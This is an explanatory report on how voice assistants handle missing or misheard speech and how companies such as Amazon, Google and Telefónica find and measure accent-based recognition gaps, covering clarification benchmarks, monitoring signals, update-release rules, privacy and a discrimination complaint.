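Many newer assistants let the model decide when to ask for clarification. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that accept audio. They replaced the words that contained the answer to a question with silence or noise, and listeners confirmed that the question could no longer be answered. A model scored 1 for asking about the missing information, 0.5 for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 for anything else. The table gives the average score out of 100 for four of the models, next to their accuracy when the key words were audible.

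| Model | Conversational questions: accuracy | Conversational questions: asking | Longer recordings: accuracy | Longer recordings: asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5% | 63.0 | 65.7% | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 25.4 | 43.8% | 36.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2% | 6.2 | 40.6% | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3% | 1.0 | 53.5% | 5.4 |

Qwen2.5-Omni answered over three-quarters of the conversational questions correctly but almost never asked for clarification when it should have, so a model that answers well won't necessarily ask when it needs to. The scores for asking aren't percentages of cases, because a refusal earns half marks. GPT-4o's score of 25.4 could mean that it asked in about a quarter of cases, or that it refused in about half and never asked. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

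Telling a model that it may decline to answer helps less than one might hope. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, November 2026) tested two systems on written questions about recordings of people reading short passages. The systems were Qwen2-Audio, which takes in sound directly, and a cascade of Whisper and a small language model. The recordings did not contain the answers to 235 of the 376 questions.

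| System | Unanswerable questions answered anyway | The same, when told it may decline | Answerable questions refused, when told it may decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.0% | 69.8% | 0.7% |
| Cascade | 87.2% | 67.7% | 11.3% |

Both are small, older models, and the test measured whether they declined to answer, which is easier than asking a useful question. Its most practical finding is that the cascade answered only 11.1% of 126 unanswerable questions when a synthesiser read the passages, but 65.9% when people read them. The likely reason is that Whisper transcribed the synthetic voice more accurately. Qwen2-Audio showed no significant difference. A team that tests its phone agent only with synthetic callers could therefore underestimate how often the agent will answer real customers when it should decline.

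Asking a model the same question several times doesn't reliably reveal its uncertainty either. Nesterenko and colleagues sampled ten replies from Qwen2-Audio to each unanswerable question. For 92% of the questions, the model either answered all ten times or declined all ten times. A measure of disagreement between the replies did no better than chance at predicting which questions it would wrongly answer.

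A small separate program did better by reading the model's internal activity before the model replied. Given one question that the model would wrongly answer and one that it would decline, the program ranked them correctly about 77% of the time. That estimate depends on only 25 questions in the smaller category, and the researchers haven't yet used the program to control a live assistant.

Both benchmarks test whether a model notices missing information. Neither covers a "fifteen" misheard as "fifty", so even a model that passed both could place the wrong order. Developers can put the safeguard in ordinary software outside the model. The model can still phrase the confirmation question, but the software blocks the order until the user has confirmed the address and the amount.

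## Finding poorly served users after release

Confirmation questions limit the damage from each error, but a company still has to find out which customers get most of the errors. An audit before release covers only the groups that someone thought to recruit. After release, developers rarely know a user's accent, and the people the product serves worst may stop using it, which makes the average look better. The recogniser may also change. In its *Amazon Transcribe* service card, which describes the recogniser as of May 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says it deploys routine improvements without telling customers, so the transcript of the same audio may change over time. A new model can make many more errors for one accent group even if its overall score is better.

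### Amazon's study of Alexa users

*Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon looked for poorly served Alexa users in the United States. The researchers didn't know who the speakers were, so they tried two ways of grouping them.

The first used census data to find US ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents shared a demographic characteristic. The researchers tried several characteristics and kept the one with the largest gap, but they don't name it in the paper. The group covered 431 of 41,696 ZIP codes.

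The other method used only the sound of the voice.

1. **Describe each voice.** A network turns the wake word at the start of a request into a list of numbers, and software combines the lists for each speaker.
2. **Form clusters.** Software sorts the speakers into 50 clusters of similar voices.
3. **Rank the clusters.** The 10% of clusters with the lowest average confidence scores become the worse-served group.

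| | ZIP codes | Similar voices |
|---|---|---|
| Worse-served group's share of the data | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| Relative WER gap with everyone else | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| All three transcribers disagreed, worse-served group | 26.2% | 16.7% |
| All three transcribers disagreed, everyone else | 16.9% | 11.8% |

Grouping speakers by voice identified far more of the errors than grouping them by ZIP code. If each group's share of the data equals its share of the words, closing the ZIP-code gap would remove about 0.3% of all errors, and closing the voice gap about 6%. But the 65.0% gap can't be attributed to accent, because the researchers hadn't analysed who was in the worst clusters, which could include children or people in noisy rooms. They also chose those clusters for their low confidence scores, so a large gap was to be expected.

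The disagreement between transcribers complicates both results. Dheram and colleagues suggest that transcribers, like the recogniser, may have had too little experience of the worse-served group's speech. The recordings may also have been less clear. Either way, the group's reference transcripts are probably less accurate, which could distort its error rate. The researchers also dropped the 3.9% of utterances with the lowest confidence, reasoning that these were typically noise. If some contained speech that the recogniser couldn't handle, the test missed some of the worst failures.

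### Two remedies that didn't add up

Dheram and colleagues then tried to narrow the ZIP-code gap in another Amazon recogniser, where it was 56.3%. They oversampled the poorly served group, raising its share of the training speech from 0.8% to 9%, using transcripts from a stronger recogniser. They also tried giving the model an extra input indicating whether the speaker belonged to that group.

| Change | Relative WER gap | Group's errors | Other users' errors |
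|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | | |
| Oversampling | 46.2% | −5.0% | +1.6% |
| Group as an input | 38.5% | −10.0% | +1.6% |
| Both | 40.0% | −9.0% | +1.6% |

Combining the remedies did no better than the extra input alone, probably because a ZIP code is a poor guide to how someone speaks. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the group by sound, and it accepted only 40% of the added utterances. The label on the rest may have confused the model. But the classifier's threshold was fairly strict, so the group's true share of the added utterances could be higher.

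Amazon didn't publish the error rates, but the percentages fit a fall from 10.0% to 9.0% for the group with the extra input and a rise from 6.4% to 6.5% for everyone else. On those figures, the model would get one more word in a hundred right for the group and one more in a thousand wrong for other users. Because the other users supply 99.2% of the data, the model would make about 12 new errors for each one it removed. However, the true rise could be close to zero, because rates rounded to one decimal place can't show a change smaller than 0.1 points. A company could reasonably accept such a small loss per person, but it should measure the loss more precisely first.

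### Later work at Google and Telefónica

Google's researchers combined location with the sound of the voice. Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, trained a classifier to recognise African American English. They used it to pick out voice searches from the southern United States and from 70 large metropolitan areas, and a stronger recogniser transcribed these for fine-tuning. The WERs on their main test set were:

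| Speech used for fine-tuning | Other English | African American English | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| South and large cities | 5.2% | 6.0% | 15.4% |
| South only | 5.5% | 6.1% | 10.9% |

The version with the smallest gap made more errors for both groups than the version trained on both sets of searches, so a team that chose models by the gap alone would have released the worse one.

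The classifier also selected the test recordings, and it identified only 30.6% of the African American English in a broader set. The gains may not extend to the speakers it misses.

Wake words need a separate check because a missed one leaves no transcript. In *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026) trained a Spanish wake-word detector for the telecoms company Telefónica without using information about speakers' accents. They tried altering the frequencies in the training speech and having the small detector learn from a much larger model. One of their methods reduced a measure of disparity between accents by 40.48%. This is an early indication at best, because the test had only 47 speakers and left out any group with fewer than 20 recordings.

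### Signals that need no transcript

Transcribing every request would be expensive and intrusive, but a product's ordinary records contain signs of trouble.

| Signal | What it may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user repeats or rewords a request within 30 seconds | The assistant misheard | People also change their minds |
| The user cancels an action straight away | The tool call was wrong | Nobody cancels an error they haven't noticed |
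| A caller hangs up or asks for a person | The conversation failed | Some callers always prefer a person |
| The device wakes just after a near miss | It missed the wake word the first time | A device that never wakes may leave no record |
| The confidence score is low | The transcript is doubtful | The scores may be less accurate for some accents |
| A new customer stops using the assistant within three months | The customer gave up | The customer may have bought another device |

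These signals are most useful for comparing groups on the same task, because a request with an unusual name will need repeating more often than "stop". If 10% of requests need repeating, a sample of 1,000 requests, each from a different person, has a margin of error of about ±1.9 percentage points.

A team then needs to listen to some of the recordings, with permission. A random sample from each group gives an estimate of that group's error rate. A second sample, chosen because of the warning signs, helps to find causes. It can't replace the random sample, because it would exaggerate the error rate and leave out mistakes that the user didn't notice and the recogniser didn't flag.

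Confidence scores may not reveal every poorly served group. In the Alexa study, the ZIP-code group's average score was 11.7% below the overall average, in line with its higher error rate. But a recogniser can be overconfident about one accent, and a monitor that ranks groups by confidence would then miss that group's extra errors. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports that scores also vary with the speaker's emotion, the length of the utterance and the recogniser. A team can use the random samples to check the scores for each group.

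Confidence scores from two models aren't directly comparable either. *On Modeling ASR Word Confidence* (2019) describes a test of nine recognisers that Apple had used for Siri at different times. Choosing the transcript with the highest raw score increased errors in 78.1% of trials. After the researchers adjusted the scores to match actual accuracy, choosing by score beat the best single recogniser every time. A rise in average confidence after an update is therefore weak evidence that errors have fallen. AWS readjusts its scores with each update for this reason.

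### A fixed test set for each group

Usage changes with the seasons and with each new feature, so a team also needs a test that stays the same. AWS regularly runs its service on fixed reference recordings and automatically sends alerts if the error rate or speed changes significantly. A customer can do the same with recordings from each accent group among its users. If the recordings and settings stay the same, a lasting change in the results must come from the service.

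Public recordings are a possible starting point. A set from Sonos contains about 170,000 smart-speaker commands from 1,038 people, according to *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026). *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) lists its eight dialect groups as six US regions, "Asian" and "Latino". The recordings are clean and similar in quality, according to *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026). This makes accents easier to compare, but the set leaves out speech recorded in kitchens or over bad phone lines. The Glasgow housing association would have to record its own tenants, and should keep the recordings private so that no vendor can tune a recogniser to them.

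A fixed set of test recordings eventually goes out of date. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* notes that the dialect's sounds, words and style keep changing. A team can add new speakers every year and keep the old recordings to compare updates.

### When to block an update

Before releasing a new model, AWS checks that accuracy and speed haven't fallen beyond set thresholds, and it can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Its service card also mentions a fairness review, but it doesn't give the thresholds or explain whether they apply to each accent. A team that controls its own recogniser could use this rule:

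1. **Set a limit.** Before testing, decide how much worse any group's WER may get, for example 1 percentage point. Set a similar limit for task success.
2. **Compare the same recordings.** Run the old and new versions on the fixed test set and calculate the change for each speaker.
3. **Add the margin of error.** For each group, this is 1.96 × the spread of the changes / √(number of speakers).
4. **Decide.** Release the update only if the average change plus the margin is below the limit for every group.

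If the changes have a spread of 4 points and the test includes 100 Scottish speakers, the margin is about 0.8 points. Suppose their average WER rises by 0.5 points. The true rise could be as much as 1.3 points, so the team should hold the update back and test more people. If their average WER falls by 0.5 points, the update passes for that group.

The rule is cautious, so with small test sets it often rejects harmless updates. An update that makes no real difference to a group would still fail about 30% of the time with 100 speakers, and about 2% of the time with 250. Checking many small groups this way could block nearly every update, so a team may prefer to set a looser limit for small groups, then release the update gradually and monitor how often people in those groups repeat or cancel requests.

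A customer of a managed service usually can't block an update, but it can keep a second recogniser ready or negotiate a contract that requires notice of changes.

### Privacy when grouping users

Developers have to learn something about their users to find the poorly served ones, and some developers aren't allowed to do so. For privacy reasons, *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering* (2023) could not use ZIP codes or numerical descriptions of voices on data from assistants, so it could not have used either of Amazon's methods.

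A company that clusters its users by voice may face legal risk, because the numbers that describe a voice can also identify the speaker. Robert (2026), in *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints*, reports a class action by Walmart customers. Richards (2026), in *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*, describes one under an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting such data. The claims in both cases are allegations, and neither case concerns accent testing.

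The safest approach is a panel of customers from each accent group who agree to the monitoring and describe their own accents. Volunteers may be more patient than other customers, so the company should also watch overall cancellations and complaints. If it clusters voices, it can ask for consent, delete the numerical descriptions after assigning the clusters, and report results only for large groups.

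### What companies disclose about accents

Amazon publishes some results by group, but they are hard to compare over time. In the May 2026 card, AWS reports word error rates of 0.9% for native English speakers and 4.8% for non-native speakers, on read speech from 23 groups, but doesn't give a rate for each group. AWS describes this as performing "reasonably well", although the second rate is more than five times the first.

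The earlier cards used a different measure, F1, which combines the share of transcribed words that are right with the share of spoken words the recogniser captured. For the November 2023 version in US English, AWS's *Amazon Transcribe* (2024) reports only that F1 was at least 92% for each of 65 groups. For the December 2023 version in British English, AWS's *Amazon Transcribe* (2025) reports minimums of 93% for British and Welsh English and 89% for Scottish English. A minimum describes the worst group, so these figures don't show how well the service recognised the average Scottish speaker.

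The worst-served group can change from one dataset to another, which is an argument against naming it but also a good reason to publish every group's error rate and the number of speakers tested, so that buyers can judge which differences are reliable.

Google's latest change to its assistant, announced in November, gives Gemini 66 regional voices (Joshi, 2026, *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app*). They cover seven language variants and include Scottish, Geordie and Scouse (Keverenge, 2026, *Google expands Gemini’s voice options with 66 new regional accents*). The addition of a Scottish voice is no evidence that Gemini understands Glaswegians any better. An update in June did change voice input, extending it to more than 70 languages and letting users mix them in one request (Gangwar, 2026, *The Gemini app's mic just got a major upgrade for multilingual users*). Support for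 more languages doesn't show how well the app handles different accents within each one.

### A legal complaint about unequal recognition

Anti-discrimination law can apply to speech recognition. For example, in *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents D.K., a Deaf and Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit. The complaint alleges that Intuit and HireVue, which supplied an automated video interview, broke Colorado's anti-discrimination law and two federal laws against discrimination at work. HireVue denied the allegations, according to New England Biz Law Update (2025).

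According to the complaint, Intuit used software to check how closely staff followed a script on customer calls. The software misrecognized D.K.'s deaf-accented speech and reported departures from the script that she hadn't made. Her supervisors told her that nothing could be done to measure this more accurately, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat. In 2024, she applied for a promotion, had to take the HireVue interview and didn't get the job.

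The evidence about D.K.'s interview is indirect. The ACLU cites research in which several recognisers did far worse with deaf speakers, but it gives no error rate for HireVue's system on D.K.'s answers. A correct transcript would not guarantee a fair score either. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which Google and OpenAI models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers who read the same words.

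The ACLU argues that Intuit knew about the problem from its own call-scoring software, and that HireVue knew or should have known from published research. If a court accepted both arguments, a company could be held liable for failing to address a gap it had found or for never checking for one, even though the laws in the complaint don't set a maximum word error rate.
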